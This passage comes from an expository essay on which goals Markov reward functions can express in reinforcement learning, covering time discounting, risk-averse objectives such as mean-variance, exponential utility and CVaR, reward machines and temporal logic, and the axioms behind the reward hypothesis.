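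Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is an alternative that multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor β. With β = 0.9 and no other discounting, 110 tomorrow is worth 99, less than 100 today, but when both payments are in the future, 110 a day later is still worth more than 100. In the first experiment, everyone who fits this model also fits exponential discounting, and in the second it adds very few people. Only about half of the participants fit any model that adds up a separate concave utility for each date, so changing the discount weights alone can't explain the other half's choices.

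Some of these failures may reflect inconsistent choices rather than a particular attitude to time. *External and internal consistency of choices made in convex time budgets* (Chakraborty, Calford and colleagues, 2017) finds that participants in the Andreoni and Sprenger experiment frequently violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, a basic consistency requirement that doesn't involve discounting.

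*Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) shows that an earlier test for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumers accepts some data that no such consumer could produce.

Gauthier examined two years of checkout records from 494 American households and found that none fits exponential discounting exactly. To measure each household's departure, Gauthier calculated how much more expensive the alternatives would have to be for its purchases to count as optimal. An efficiency of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0.8 means the alternatives would have to cost 25% more. The average is 0.80 and the highest is 0.956. The assumption that households maximize some fixed utility function within each period fits much better, with an average of 0.955. Most of the departure comes from the additional requirement of time consistency, for which the average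 is 0.84.

However, an exact test is very sensitive to errors in the data. In simulations in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018), a standard exact test rejected exponential discounting 79.4% of the time, even though the simulated consumers did discount exponentially. In separate work on the same checkout records, Gauthier allows for errors in the recorded prices and finds that many consumers' behavior is consistent with exponential discounting.

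## A gambler who dislikes variance

Our saver cared about when payments arrive, but a gambler may also care how uncertain they are. Two policies can have the same expected return but very different risks, and a Markov reward treats them as equal.

One way to penalize risk is to score each policy by the mean of its return minus λ times the variance. Bowling and colleagues describe a two-step example. The agent first receives a payment of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. The state doesn't record the first payment, and there is no discounting. With λ = 3, the four deterministic plans score as follows:

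| Plan | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate (1 after 0, 0 after 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Repeat the first payment | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Compensating scores 1 and always taking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, so compensating is better whenever λ is above 2. Randomizing doesn't help, because it adds variance.

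A stationary policy can't compensate, because its choice of action can't depend on the first payment. Under a Markov reward, the value of each action at the second step doesn't depend on the first payment either. So if compensating is optimal, both actions must be equally good, and since this is the agent's only choice, all policies tie. An observer who sees the agent compensate can therefore reject every Markov reward on these states except the degenerate ones, under which all policies tie.

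In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) use nearly the same example but require the variance to be zero. They warn that such an agent may try to lose money after an unexpected gain. In the example, always taking 1 pays at least as much as compensating and sometimes more, so the agent gives up money just to make its return predictable. A fund manager judged on the mean and variance of the year's return could have the same incentive after a good first half.

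### Curving the return

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a guaranteed $900,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble has the higher expected payment, but most people would take the guaranteed money. If utility is the square root of the amount, the guaranteed payment has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707.

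If a designer takes the square root of every reward to get the same caution, the agent will dislike payments that are uneven over time, even when there is no risk. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can have 4 now, or 1 now and 1 at each of the next two steps. The first option has a return of 4 and the second 2.71. After we take square roots, the first is worth 2 and the second is still worth 2.71, so the agent chooses the option with the smaller original return.

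Skalse and Abate prove that every such attempt fails. Their Theorem 2 concerns two Markov rewards with the same discount factor γ, which must be at least 0.5. Let G₁ and G₂ be their returns. If G₁ and G₂ rank all histories in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive b. "All histories" means every infinite sequence of state-action pairs, whether or not a particular environment allows it.

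We can see why with three state-action pairs that have rewards of 0, 1 and 4 under the first reward. When γ is at least 0.5, the discounted weights of all the steps after a given step add up to at least the weight of that step. A history that uses only the first and third pairs can therefore put any fraction of its total weight on the third, depending on which steps use it. If that fraction is a quarter, the history has the same return as repeating the middle pair forever. The second reward must preserve this tie, so it must put the middle pair a quarter of the way from the lowest to the highest, whereas square roots would put it halfway. The same argument applies to every other pair, so the second reward is a rescaled copy of the first.

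Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but the theorem needs some lower limit. With γ = 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, returns work like decimal numbers, so the first step where two histories differ in reward decides which is better. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 rank all histories in the same order, but they aren't a rescaled copy of the first set. Similar examples exist for any γ below 1/3. The limit makes little practical difference, since γ is usually at least 0.9.

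An increasing utility function ranks histories in the same order as the return. By the theorem, a Markov reward could have that utility as its return only if the utility were a straight-line function of the original return. The standard risk-averse utilities are all curved: the exponential 1 − exp(−αG), powers such as the square root, the logarithm, and the quadratic G − αG² below its peak. So no Markov reward with the same constant γ has any of them as its return, unless all histories had the same original return. An agent that maximizes the expected return of any reward that preserves the ranking is therefore as indifferent to risk as one that maximizes the original.

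The theorem can fail if we consider only the histories that are possible in one environment. Suppose the environment is shaped like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. We can then tell from the state everything the agent has received, and make each reward the increase in utility at that step, adjusted for discounting. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the same reward would produce different behavior elsewhere.

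### An exception for exponential utility

Theorem 2 also assumes a constant discount factor. If the factor can depend on the transition, as White and Pitis allow, a Markov reward can express exponential utility. Suppose the original return is undiscounted, and write it as a first payment r plus the rest, G′. Then

1 − exp(−α(r + G′)) = [1 − exp(−αr)] + exp(−αr) · [1 − exp(−αG′)]

because the two copies of exp(−αr) on the right cancel. The utility of the whole history is therefore a reward of 1 − exp(−αr) plus exp(−αr) times the utility of the rest. We can split up the rest in the same way until the history ends. So the utility equals the return of the reward 1 − exp(−αr) with discount factor exp(−αr), which is the form of reward and discount in Bowling and colleagues' main theorem.

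For example, let α = ln 2, so that exp(−α) = 1/2, and suppose the agent receives two payments of 1. The utility of their sum is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In the step-by-step calculation, each payment gives a reward of 1/2, and the first payment halves the weight of the second, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. The two calculations agree for every history, so they also agree in expectation, and the new reward ranks all policies correctly in every environment.

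Each payment of 1 halves the weight of everything that comes later. But it does so for all the agent's remaining options, so it doesn't change which is best, and the agent can ignore what it has already received.

A Markov reward function can't express a square-root utility of total winnings. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 10 at random, then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. After a payment of 0, the certain 1 gives a utility of 1 and the gamble an average of 0.87. After a payment of 10, the certain 1 gives 3.32 and the gamble an average of 3.38. The best policy therefore gambles only after a payment of 10, and unlike the compensating plan, it never throws money away.

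If payments can be negative, some discount factors exceed 1. With α = ln 2, a loss of 1 gives a reward of −1 and doubles the weight of what follows, so a later gain of 1 cancels it. Bowling and colleagues' main theorem requires discount factors to be at most 1, but they also prove a version without that limit.

If the original return is discounted, the last term in the equation contains exp(−αγG′) instead of exp(−αG′). The agent's risk aversion is then α at the first step, αγ at the second, αγ² at the third and so on. Suppose α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and at every step the agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. It should take the certain reward for the first seven steps and gamble from then on, because later gambles make up less of the discounted total. The best policy may depend on the time step, so *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) treats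 learning a good stationary policy as a separate problem.

### Why a variance penalty is different

Maximizing expected utility satisfies the independence axiom however curved the utility function is, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. A variance penalty violates the axiom. With λ = 2, a certain 1 scores 1. An even chance of 1 or 2 has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so it also scores 1. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with a certain 2. The first mixture is an even chance of 1 or 2 and still scores 1. The second gives 1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, with mean 1.75 and variance 0.1875, so it scores 1.375. Mixing both options with the same outcome has broken their tie, which the axiom forbids.

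Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in the two-step example to their axiom about time, temporal γ-indifference, and say that adding to the state can fix it. If the state records the first payment, a policy-matching reward makes compensating the only optimal policy. But even with that state, no Markov reward reproduces the ranking of all policies. With λ = 2, compensating and always taking 1 both score 1. A third policy takes 1 after a first payment of 0, and tosses a coin for the second payment after a first payment of 1. Its occupancies are halfway between those of the other two, so any Markov reward that gives those two equal value must give the third that value as well. But the third policy scores only 0.875. The example therefore also violates independence, and adding memory cannot fix that.

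The two kinds of risk aversion agree when returns are normally distributed. An agent with exponential utility then values a gamble at its mean minus α/2 times its variance. (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give this formula without the factor of one half.)

### Planning backwards

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by starting at the last step and working backwards. In each state it chooses the best action, and the earlier steps then need only a single number to describe what that state is worth. Howard and Matheson showed in 1972 that this also works for exponential utility. Instead of an expected return, each state gets a certainty equivalent, which is the certain payment that the agent would consider equally good:

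C(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) − (1/α) · ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−α C(s′)) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With α = ln 2, for example, an even chance of 0 or 2 has a certainty equivalent of about 0.68, while its mean is 1.

Marthe and colleagues prove that for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives that this method always optimizes exactly, apart from others that produce the same rankings. (An objective is continuous if a small change in the distribution of returns changes its score only a little.) Their proof uses two conditions. The first, independence, lets the agent choose its action in one state without considering what happens in the others. The second is that adding the same amount to both options never reverses a preference, which lets the agent ignore earlier payments. Square-root utility fails the second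 condition, as the example of the gambler who had already received 10 showed. A variance penalty meets the second condition but fails independence.

The result still holds if the algorithm stores the entire distribution of future returns for each state, as distributional reinforcement learning does, because the state doesn't record the rewards the agent has already received.

### Keeping a running total

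The solution is to add that information to the state. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's stock, and trace its use to 2011 work by Bäuerle and Ott. Without discounting, we can then express any expected utility f by making each reward equal to the increase in utility:

reward = f(new total) − f(old total)

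For the agent with square-root utility, a payment of 1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent has nothing, and about 0.15 if it already has 10. The rewards add up to the utility of the final total minus the utility of the initial total. So this reward is Markov on the enlarged state and ranks all policies correctly.

The starting total can also serve as an instruction. Suppose an agent gets 1 for each apple it collects, and its utility is minus the total's distance from zero. If it starts at −3, it should collect three apples, and if it starts at −2, it should collect two. Pires and colleagues trained a single agent this way to reach various requested scores in Pong. They also point out that Keramati and Gutkin had used the same kind of reward to model animals that try to keep their internal state near a set point. In that model, food is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer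 to the set point.

With discounting, the stock has to be divided by γ at each step to keep it comparable with future payments:

new stock = (old stock + payment)/γ

The conversion to a reward now works only if multiplying the total by γ leaves preferences unchanged, as it does for the distance from zero and the square root. Exponential utility fails this condition because the agent becomes less cautious over time. Earlier work by Bäuerle and Rieder also stores the accumulated discount γᵗ, which identifies the current time step.

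Pires and colleagues prove that this conversion is possible only for expected utilities. For example, suppose a designer considers any chance of a negative return unacceptable, and all policies that avoid it equally good. A version of dynamic programming that stores both the stock and the distribution of future returns can optimize this objective when the task has a fixed length and no discounting. But no reward on the enlarged state expresses the designer's ranking of policies, because the ranking violates independence. An acceptable option is better than an unacceptable one, but mixing each one equally with another unacceptable option makes both mixtures unacceptable, so they tie. Mixing can create ties but never reverses a preference, which is why this version of dynamic programming still works.

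### Searching for the right target

A variance penalty isn't an expected utility, but we can optimize it by solving a series of expected-utility problems. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, replace the mean in the definition of variance with a guess y. The average of (G − y)² is smallest when y is the true mean, and it then equals the variance. Therefore

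mean − λ · variance = max over y of E[G − λ(G − y)²]

For a fixed y, the right side is an expected utility, which the agent can maximize by keeping a running total. Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current y and setting y to that policy's mean.

In the two-step example with λ = 3, if the guess is 1, returns of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −3, 1 and −1, so the agent compensates. If the guess is 1.5, the utilities are −6.75, 0.25 and 1.25, so the agent always takes 1. That policy's mean return is 1.5, which matches the guess, so the algorithm stops with a score of 0.75, although compensating would score 1. Xia and Yu prove that their algorithm reaches a local optimum and give a condition under which that optimum is also global.

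The equation also implies that any policy optimal under a variance penalty maximizes some expected utility, the one with y set to the policy's own mean. An observer who sees only that policy, in one known environment, can't tell which of the two objectives the agent has. The difference appears in how the agent ranks other policies, such as the mixtures above.

Planning with a variance penalty can be very slow, because the number of possible total rewards may double with every step. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even deciding whether some policy has zero variance is NP-hard. They start from a known hard problem, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. In their environment, a coin toss either ends the task with a return of 0 or sends the agent down the list, where it must choose to gain or lose each number in turn. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses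 cancel, which means the two groups have equal sums. When the rewards are small whole numbers, there are few possible totals, so their algorithms run quickly.

Another common measure of risk, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. It also violates independence. In an example from Pires and colleagues, which uses the worst half of cases, a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0, and an even chance of −1 or 2 scores −1. If each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by a guaranteed 2, the first still scores 0 but the second scores 0.5, so the preference reverses.

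Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR also searches for a target. If τ is the fraction of worst cases, then

CVaR = max over y of { y − E[shortfall of G below y]/τ }

Suppose the return is the number of heads in two coin tosses and τ is one half. In the worst half of cases, no heads and one head are equally likely, so the CVaR is 0.5. The formula gives the same answer with y = 1, since the expected shortfall is 0.25 and 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For each target, the agent minimizes the expected shortfall, and it needs only the original state and the running total to do so.

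In the usual version of this method, described in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), every reward is zero until the end, when the agent receives a penalty equal to the shortfall. The agent therefore gets no feedback along the way, which makes learning difficult. One alternative is to apply the risk measure separately at each step, which avoids the running total. But *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that this may not measure the worst cases of the whole return. For the two coin tosses, the worst half of each toss is 0, so the step-by-step measure is 0. The correct value is 0.5, because two tails in a row happen only a quarter of the time and so make up only part of the worst half of cases.

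## Tasks about memory and possibility

The gambler's running total summarizes the past in one number. Other tasks depend on the order of past events. In "Fetch the ore, then go to the market", reaching the market is worth something only if the agent already has the ore. An agent can obey "Always be able to return to the start" without ever returning, so this task concerns what the agent could do, not what it does or has done.

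### Keeping track of progress

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task on a grid. The agent has to find equipment, then find gold or platinum, then take it to the market, and falling into a trap ends the episode. If the state includes only the agent's square, no Markov reward function can give the right rewards, because the reward for entering the market should be 1 when the agent has gold and 0 when it has nothing.

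A reward machine solves this problem with a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of internal states and rules for moving between them when certain events occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. The machine for the mining task has five states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Finds equipment | Equipped | 0 |
| Equipped | Finds platinum | Has platinum | 0 |
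| Equipped | Finds gold | Has gold | 0 |
| Has platinum | Reaches market | Finished | 1.1 |
| Has gold | Reaches market | Finished | 1 |
| Any unfinished state | Falls into a trap | Finished | 0 |

All other events give no reward and leave the machine state unchanged, so an agent gets no credit for passing the gold before it has equipment.

The state can instead be a pair, made up of the agent's square and the machine state. The reward then depends only on the current pair and the next move, so it is Markov. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that every policy keeps its original value under this construction, and that the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The state space becomes up to five times as large. Q-learning can make up for some of this growth, because a single move on the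 grid shows what would have happened in every machine state, and the learner can update its estimates for all of them.

Memory also helps with "always move in the same direction", which no Markov reward on positions can express. The machine only needs to record the direction of the first move. The reward is 0 for the first move and every later move in the same direction, and −1 for any other move. The agent gets the maximum return of 0 exactly when it never changes direction. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) addresses the general problem of rewards that depend on history.

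This task differs slightly from the original, which accepted only four policies, each with one direction for the whole grid. If the robot may start in any of nine cells, it can now choose a different first direction for each starting cell, so there are 4⁹ optimal combinations. No memory of the current run can exclude the extra combinations, because a policy's value is an average over the starting cells. If going up everywhere and going down everywhere are both optimal, going up from some starting cells and down from others is optimal too.

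### What finite machines leave out

A finite machine can't count without limit. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, give the example of an event A that occurs any number of times, followed by an event B that must occur equally often. Suppose the task is to collect some parcels and then deliver exactly as many, and the machine has 100 states. There are 101 possible counts from 0 to 100 parcels, so at least two of them, say 40 and 60, must leave the machine in the same state. From then on, the machine gives the same rewards for the same deliveries in both runs, so it can't reward exactly 40 deliveries in one and exactly 60 in the other.

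In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to reward machines. A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find a treasure in a maze and then retrace its route to the exit. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in, and removes the top one when the agent reverses it on the way out. Routes of up to ten moves give 1,398,101 possible stacks, but the agent only needs to see the top symbol to know its next move, so it has to distinguish only five possibilities, including an empty stack.

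Other machines use counters. As Varricchione and colleagues note, two counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine, so a machine with two counters can track anything a computer program could compute from the history.

Donnelly and colleagues instead let the machine store values in variables. In their test, the agent saw a number from 1 to 10 and later had to visit a certain square that many times. It learned the task for every number, while agents with counting machines failed for numbers above 3. But the experimenters had defined the counting machines' inputs only up to 3. The test therefore shows that variables save the designer work, but it doesn't show that counting machines can't express the task. If the stored values have no upper limit, the enlarged state space is infinite, and the usual convergence guarantees for Q-learning no longer apply.

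Corazza and colleagues (shorter version published in 2022) use reward machines that give random rewards to model noisy ones, such as a fluctuating market price. Two machines that always give the same rewards on average have the same optimal policies, so noise doesn't change which policies a machine can make optimal. Noise does matter when the agent has to infer the machine from the rewards it receives, because a method that treats every reward as exact will either find no machine that fits or build a very large one that fits the noise.

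All these machines usually need someone to define events such as "gold" or "market" and write a function that detects them. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces this function with formulas about the raw state, such as inequalities between coordinates.

### Goals in temporal logic

Designers can also describe a task with a formula and have software build the automaton. The formula can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The agent's goal is then to maximize the probability that its run satisfies the formula. If the task ends at a fixed step, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this method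 for several agents at once.

In a task that never ends, discounting can favor the wrong choice. Suppose an agent must eventually reach a goal and chooses once between a jump and a queue. The jump reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails forever. The queue has a 1% chance of reaching the goal at every later step, so the agent is certain to reach it eventually. The queue is therefore the better choice. But if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the jump is worth 0.9 and the queue only about 0.08.

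If the designer knew these probabilities, they could make the queue the better choice by also giving a reward of 1 for joining it. But Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities, even if it can depend on the whole history. If the jump always works and the queue never moves, the reward must favor the jump by some margin. If the queue does move, but so slowly that it almost certainly stays still during the steps that carry most of the discounted weight, queueing has nearly the same value as before. The jump then still has the higher value even if we give it a small chance of failure, although only the queue is now certain to reach the goal.

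A higher discount factor can help. In the example, any factor above about 0.9989 makes the queue the better choice. If the agent has only a one in 10,000 chance per step, the factor must exceed about 0.99999. Alur and colleagues describe similar methods for all LTL goals, but how close to 1 the factor must be depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

We can avoid discounting if we rank policies by their long-run average reward per step. For "eventually reach the goal", a machine that gives a reward of 1 on every step after arrival works, because the expected long-run average equals the probability of arriving.

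Some tasks still need the machine's memory when reward is averaged over the long run. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then waits at home forever has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves home, because both averages equal the reward for one step of waiting. No Markov reward on the car's location can therefore make one visit better than none. A machine that counts visits as zero, one, or more than one can do so by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The paper proves that every LTL goal has a finite machine that works without knowledge of the transition probabilities, which answers a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

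But goals about an unlimited future are hard to learn. Suppose one device never fails and another has a one in a million chance of failing at each step. A test of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but the second device is certain to fail eventually. Alur and colleagues prove that for goals such as "always stay safe", no algorithm can guarantee in advance a limit on how many bad policies it will try, unless the limit depends on the unknown probabilities. Discounted rewards allow such guarantees because they give little weight to the distant future, but this also makes "eventually" and "always" hard to express with them.

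### What the agent could do

LTL describes what happens in a run, but a task such as "always be able to return to the start" depends on what the environment makes possible. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and define a modal reward R(s, a, τ) that can depend on the transition function τ as well as on the state and action. They suggest that modal tasks could make agents more robust. For example, a robot trained in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it avoids states from which an accident is possible, not just those where the simulation shows one.

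Suppose the agent in the two-room world starts in room A. It gets 1 per step in room B, but loses 2 per step in any room from which it can't get back to A. If the door works in both directions, the agent should go to B and stay there. If the door locks behind it, so that "switch" does nothing in B, each step in B is worth −1 and the agent should stay in A.

Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 3 that, in any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. We can find it by substituting the actual transition function into the modal reward, which here gives a reward of 1 or −1 per step in B, depending on the door. They also prove that no single ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

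The second part is true by definition, because Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous when some ordinary reward gives the same ranking in every environment. To learn anything from it, we have to show that a particular task isn't vacuous.

In the locking door example, one plan is to stay in A forever and another is to go to B and stay there. Each plan produces the same sequence of rooms and actions whether or not the door locks. Any reward that depends only on this sequence therefore gives each plan the same value in both environments, so it can't favor B in one and A in the other. A reward machine doesn't help, because this holds even if the reward depends on the whole history.

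Skalse and Abate regard this as a failure of reward functions. To write an ordinary reward for "always be able to return", a designer would have to list all the states from which the agent can return, but reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments. This is a fair complaint about rewards that a designer has to write in advance.

But the agent can work out the list for itself. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent also learns how to get back to the start, and its estimate of how well it could get back becomes part of the reward for its main task. As the estimate improves, the reward approaches the correct ordinary reward for that environment. Skalse and Abate haven't implemented the method. One of their formulas multiplies the main reward by a number that is zero when return is impossible, so if the main reward were negative, the agent would get more reward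 by becoming trapped.

The designer can also test whether the agent can return. Suppose a bell rings on 10% of steps, and the agent loses 20 if it is in B when the bell rings and doesn't go to A on that step. If the state includes the bell, a single Markov reward now works with both doors. When the door opens both ways, the agent spends its time in B and goes back to A when the bell rings. When the door locks, each step in B gives a reward of 1 and an average penalty of 2, so the agent stays in A. This is a slightly different task, though, because the agent never had to go back under the original instruction.

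Theorem 3 therefore limits what a designer can write without knowing the environment, but not what an ordinary reward can explain in a known one. An observer who watches the agent in one known environment can't tell a modal task from an ordinary one. To tell them apart, the observer would have to change the lock and see whether the agent changes its plan. The agent would also have to find out about the lock. If it reads a sign on the door, we can add the sign to the state, and one ordinary reward then covers both cases.

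### When the whole history is the state

At the extreme, we can make the state the entire history so far. Any preference over histories of a fixed length then has a Markov reward, as long as it has an expected utility function u. As with the gambler's running total, the reward is the increase in utility at each step, here divided by γᵗ to cancel the discounting:

R = [u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)] / γᵗ

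Only the utilities of complete histories affect the ranking, so an unfinished history can have any utility, such as 0. To express "fetch the ore, then go to the market" with a deadline, we can give a utility of 1 to every complete history that satisfies the instruction and 0 to the others.

Some goals remain inexpressible, such as rankings that violate independence and tasks that require the agent to randomize. The locking door task also remains inexpressible, because the agent should choose differently in two environments after the same history.

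Including the full history in the state makes learning harder. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the agent never returns to the same state within a run, so it has few chances to learn from repetition.

An observer trying to explain behavior doesn't have this problem, but can no longer rule out any deterministic behavior by assuming that it maximizes a Markov reward. When the state is the whole history, every deterministic policy is stationary, including "switch on every third step". Each one's policy-matching reward therefore makes it strictly better than any policy that behaves differently.

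For example, suppose an observer watches the agent take ten actions in the two-room world, starting in A. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of "stay" and "switch". The observer wants a Markov reward that makes the agent's behavior strictly better than every alternative. The number of sequences that have such a reward depends on what the state includes:

| State | Sequences with a suitable reward |
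|---|---|
| Room | 3 |
| Room and previous action | 13 |
| Room and step number | 1,024 |
| Whole history | 1,024 |

If the state records only the room, the three sequences are ten stays, ten switches, and one switch followed by nine stays. Adding a clock to the state removes all restrictions here, because the reward can then specify the action for each step separately.

### Who chooses the state

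The tasks a Markov reward cannot express therefore depend on how we describe the state. In engineering, the designer usually chooses a description that lets the agent learn the task. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) automates part of this choice. In one of its examples, an agent has to pass through an intermediate region that contains a trap. The program uses the agent's failed runs to redraw the region without the trap, and any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. Krug and Neider's learner starts with a one-state machine and infers a new machine whenever the rewards it receives are inconsistent with the current one.

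These are sensible ways to train an agent. But an observer who kept adding to the state until some reward fitted the agent's behavior would never find behavior that no reward could fit. Krug and Neider's learner can check its machine against actual rewards, while the observer has only the behavior.

One way to define the state independently of the behavior is to include only what helps predict the next state. In the two-room world, that is just the room, because the previous action and the step number don't affect where "switch" leads. With the state defined this way, no Markov reward makes switching on every third step strictly optimal. But it isn't clear why an agent's goals should depend only on what helps predict the environment. Not wanting the same lunch two days in a row is an ordinary goal, even if yesterday's lunch has no effect on today's menu.

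We could instead include everything the agent remembers in the state, but this makes the test circular. If the agent's choices depend on something in its past, it must have some record of it. That record would then be part of the state, so no deterministic behavior could count against a Markov reward.

The alternative is to say in advance what the agent cares about, as we did when we assumed that only the amount and date of a payment mattered to the saver. If the behavior then fits no reward, either the agent isn't maximizing a reward or the assumption is wrong. The observer may respond by adding something to the state, and how much this weakens the claim depends on what they add. In the ten-step example, 1,011 of the 1,024 sequences would still refute the new claim if the observer adds the previous action, but none would if they add the step number.

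## The conditions under which a Markov reward exists

A larger state made some of the earlier tasks expressible but not others. The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues explains the difference. They prove that a Markov reward expresses a goal exactly when five conditions on preferences hold. Here, expressing a goal means reproducing its whole ranking, and the discount factor may depend on the latest step.

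### What counts as a goal

The theorem is about histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Four assumptions turn the reward hypothesis into a precise statement about them:

1. A goal is a preference between probability distributions over histories. It doesn't mention the environment, which only determines which distributions the agent can bring about.
2. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, its distribution over histories of that length is always at least as good.
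3. Maximizing reward means ranking policies by their expected discounted sums of reward, compared in the same way. The reward r and the discount factor γ depend only on the latest observation and action, and γ is between 0 and 1.
4. The reward hypothesis holds if, for every goal, some r and γ rank the policies as the goal does.

Comparing policies "from some length onward" covers long-run average reward as well as discounting, because a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total and stays ahead. But the comparison leaves two policies unranked if neither stays ahead, as when one policy's total alternates between 2 and 0 forever and the other's stays at 1.

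Bowling and colleagues also cover the case where a designer sets a goal for a separate agent. The preference is then over what the designer observes, which may include things the agent can't see.

### The axioms of expected utility

The first four conditions are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies this. Someone who can't compare a just verdict with a merciful one doesn't.
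- **Transitivity:** If an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana is at least as good as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
- **Independence:** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- **Continuity:** If an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, then some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

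Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the choice of coin made no difference. If it shows heads, the first coin gives the apple, which is better. So the first coin seems the better choice.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank options by the expected value of some utility function u. We can then reward each step with the increase in utility, but that reward may depend on the whole history, so a Markov reward requires another axiom.

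### Temporal γ-indifference

Let t be a single step, and let t·h be the history that starts with t and continues with h. Under a Markov reward,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

If we compare two continuations, A and B, the reward for t cancels:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

So putting t first multiplies the difference between any two continuations by the same factor. To say this without using utilities, we can move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t):

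[u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B)] / (1 + γ(t)) = [u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)] / (1 + γ(t))

Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires these two lotteries to be equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t is a wait that gives a reward of −1 and halves the value of whatever follows. Then t·A is worth 4 and t·B is worth 1. The first lottery gives t·A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise, so it is worth 4. The second gives t·B two-thirds of the time and A otherwise, so it is also worth 4.

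If γ(t) is 1, each lottery gives even chances of the good history and the bad one. One of the two comes after a wait, and the agent doesn't care which.

### Building the reward

To prove that the axioms are sufficient, we start with the utility function that the first four provide and shift it so that the empty history has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history consisting only of t. When we apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B, the equation above becomes u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula for a Markov reward. For the converse, any ranking by expected utility satisfies the first four axioms, and the derivation in the previous section gives the fifth.

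The resulting reward is unique except for its scale. Adding 3 to every reward can change the ranking here, unlike in the two-room world, because these preferences also compare histories of different lengths.

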